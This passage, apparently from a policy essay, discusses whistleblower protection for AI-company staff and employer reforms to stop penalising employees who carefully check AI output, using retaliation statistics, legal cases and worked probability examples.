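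The number of reports doesn't measure trust either. Six reports in a year could mean that most employees who noticed a serious problem used the channel, if there were ten of them, or that almost none did, if there were 200. The company would need a confidential survey to tell the difference. Anonymity may also be weaker than it looks. If only five people saw a particular test result, a report about it must have come from one of them or someone they told.

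### Does protection make people speak up?

Some of the best evidence comes from workplace safety. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) compared the number of safety complaints employees made to OSHA in American states where unemployment benefits changed and in states where they didn't. Employees complained more when benefits rose. Higher benefits don't make a factory more dangerous or give its staff new rights to complain, so a plausible explanation is that employees were less afraid of losing their income.

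In the earlier example, Ana kept quiet after Dev lost his promotion because speaking up was worth 10 to her and its expected harm was 16 (8% of 200). If something reduced the harm from 200 to below 125, she would speak up again, even if her manager were no more tolerant.

Unemployment benefits would not protect many AI developers' staff, who may have far more to lose in shares. Sayidali and colleagues write that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Gitau and colleagues therefore want the proposed act to protect equity explicitly. They also want it to cover retaliation that affects an employee's visa, because the employee may have to leave the country as well as losing their salary.

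Legal rights can be much weaker in practice than on paper. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects people who report fraud at companies listed on a stock exchange. Gitau and colleagues report that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the act were dismissed, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010. Delay can be as damaging as narrow coverage. Wilson and colleagues report that OSHA took nearly four years to investigate a complaint by John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower, and that another three years passed before he gave a deposition. SB 53 lets courts halt retaliation during a case, which could help avoid such delays if courts use this power promptly.

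Financial rewards give people another reason to report. Bullock and Arnold say that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers since 2012, an average of about $5 million each. According to Debevoise, awards fell steeply to $60 million in the 2025 financial year. An employee who reports that a company misled investors about its AI might qualify for an award, but neither SB 53 nor the proposed act offers awards for safety warnings.

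Stronger protection could increase the number of people who suffer retaliation. If 20 employees report concerns and 30% suffer for it, six people are harmed. If better protection halves the rate to 15% but encourages 50 to report, seven or eight are harmed. The company would hear more warnings but also lose more employees for giving them. A rise in complaints is therefore evidence that fewer people are staying silent, but it doesn't show that the company is selecting less against cautious staff.

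### What employers can change

Employers have at least five ways to change how they treat cautious staff without waiting for a retaliation case, but someone could game any of them.

| Change | Stage of selection | Main cost | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge results instead of AI use | Ratings and promotion | Managers must assess the quality of work | Staff choose easy work or leave errors for colleagues |
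| Credit staff for errors they catch | Ratings | Someone must verify the errors | Staff report trivial errors or write careless prompts to create more |
| Delay rewards until failures would show | Pay and promotion | Good staff may leave for quicker rewards | Managers hide failures or blame their successors |
| Give safety staff a separate reporting line | Ratings and dismissal | Decisions slow down, and safety staff may know less about the product | Executives cut the team's budget or leave it out of meetings |
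| Track the careers of people who raise concerns | Promotion and departure | The company needs confidential records and careful comparisons | Managers discourage formal reports, so fewer people count |

Judging results properly would help Ana only when her checking is worth the time. If 5% of AI drafts contained a serious error costing $3,000 and she caught most of them, she would score better than Ben on a good measure, but if the error rate fell to 0.5%, he would score better. An employer that wants to keep a usage target can at least lower it, as the Chinese medical-device company did.

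Counting the errors each analyst catches favors analysts whose drafts contain more errors. The insurer can avoid this by planting the same number of errors in everyone's drafts and removing any that remain before the reports go out. Ten planted errors would distinguish a very careful analyst from a careless one, but not two similarly careful analysts. An analyst who catches half of all errors on average would find seven or more of the ten about one time in six.

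Delaying rewards does little to prevent rare disasters. Suppose one of the fast employees from the earlier example has a 2% yearly chance of a disastrous error and earns a bonus of 10 a year for his extra output. His employer holds each bonus for five years and cancels whatever it still holds if he makes such an error. He never has more than 50 at stake, so his expected loss is at most 1 a year, and he still gains by skipping the checks. Delay should work better where failures are fairly common and appear within a few years. The employer must also keep holding the bonus after the employee leaves, or he can avoid the penalty by changing jobs.

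Deferred pay can also discourage staff from raising concerns. An employee has more to lose by objecting if her manager could cancel five years of bonuses than if she has already received them. The rules should therefore allow cancellation only for a verified failure, and someone outside the manager's chain of command should decide whether one occurred.

A separate reporting line for safety staff prevents the head of a product from rating the person who might delay it. But the banks' experience with risk managers suggests that safety staff also need standing, information and a career that doesn't depend on moving to the teams they oversee. A separate reporting line also doesn't protect an engineer outside the safety team who raises a concern. Debevoise advises companies to consider consulting a lawyer before taking adverse action against someone who has raised one. An employer could also require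 an independent reviewer to approve the dismissal of anyone who has done so. The main drawback would be some delay, though a manager could get around the rule by making the employee's job unpleasant until she resigned.

Tracking careers would reveal such resignations only if there were many of them. If 40 people raise concerns in a year and 15% of comparable staff normally leave, about six of the 40 would be expected to leave anyway. About 11 would have to leave before chance became an unlikely explanation, so most companies would need to combine several years of data. A manager could also use a list of everyone who has raised a concern to find people to punish, which is a good reason for an outside body to keep it.

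None of these changes affects who gets hired. The insurer could give applicants an AI draft containing planted errors and score them on both the errors they find and the time they take. But applicants will check carefully when they know they are being tested. The insurer would have to keep planting errors in the drafts they are given after hiring them to find out whether they still check.
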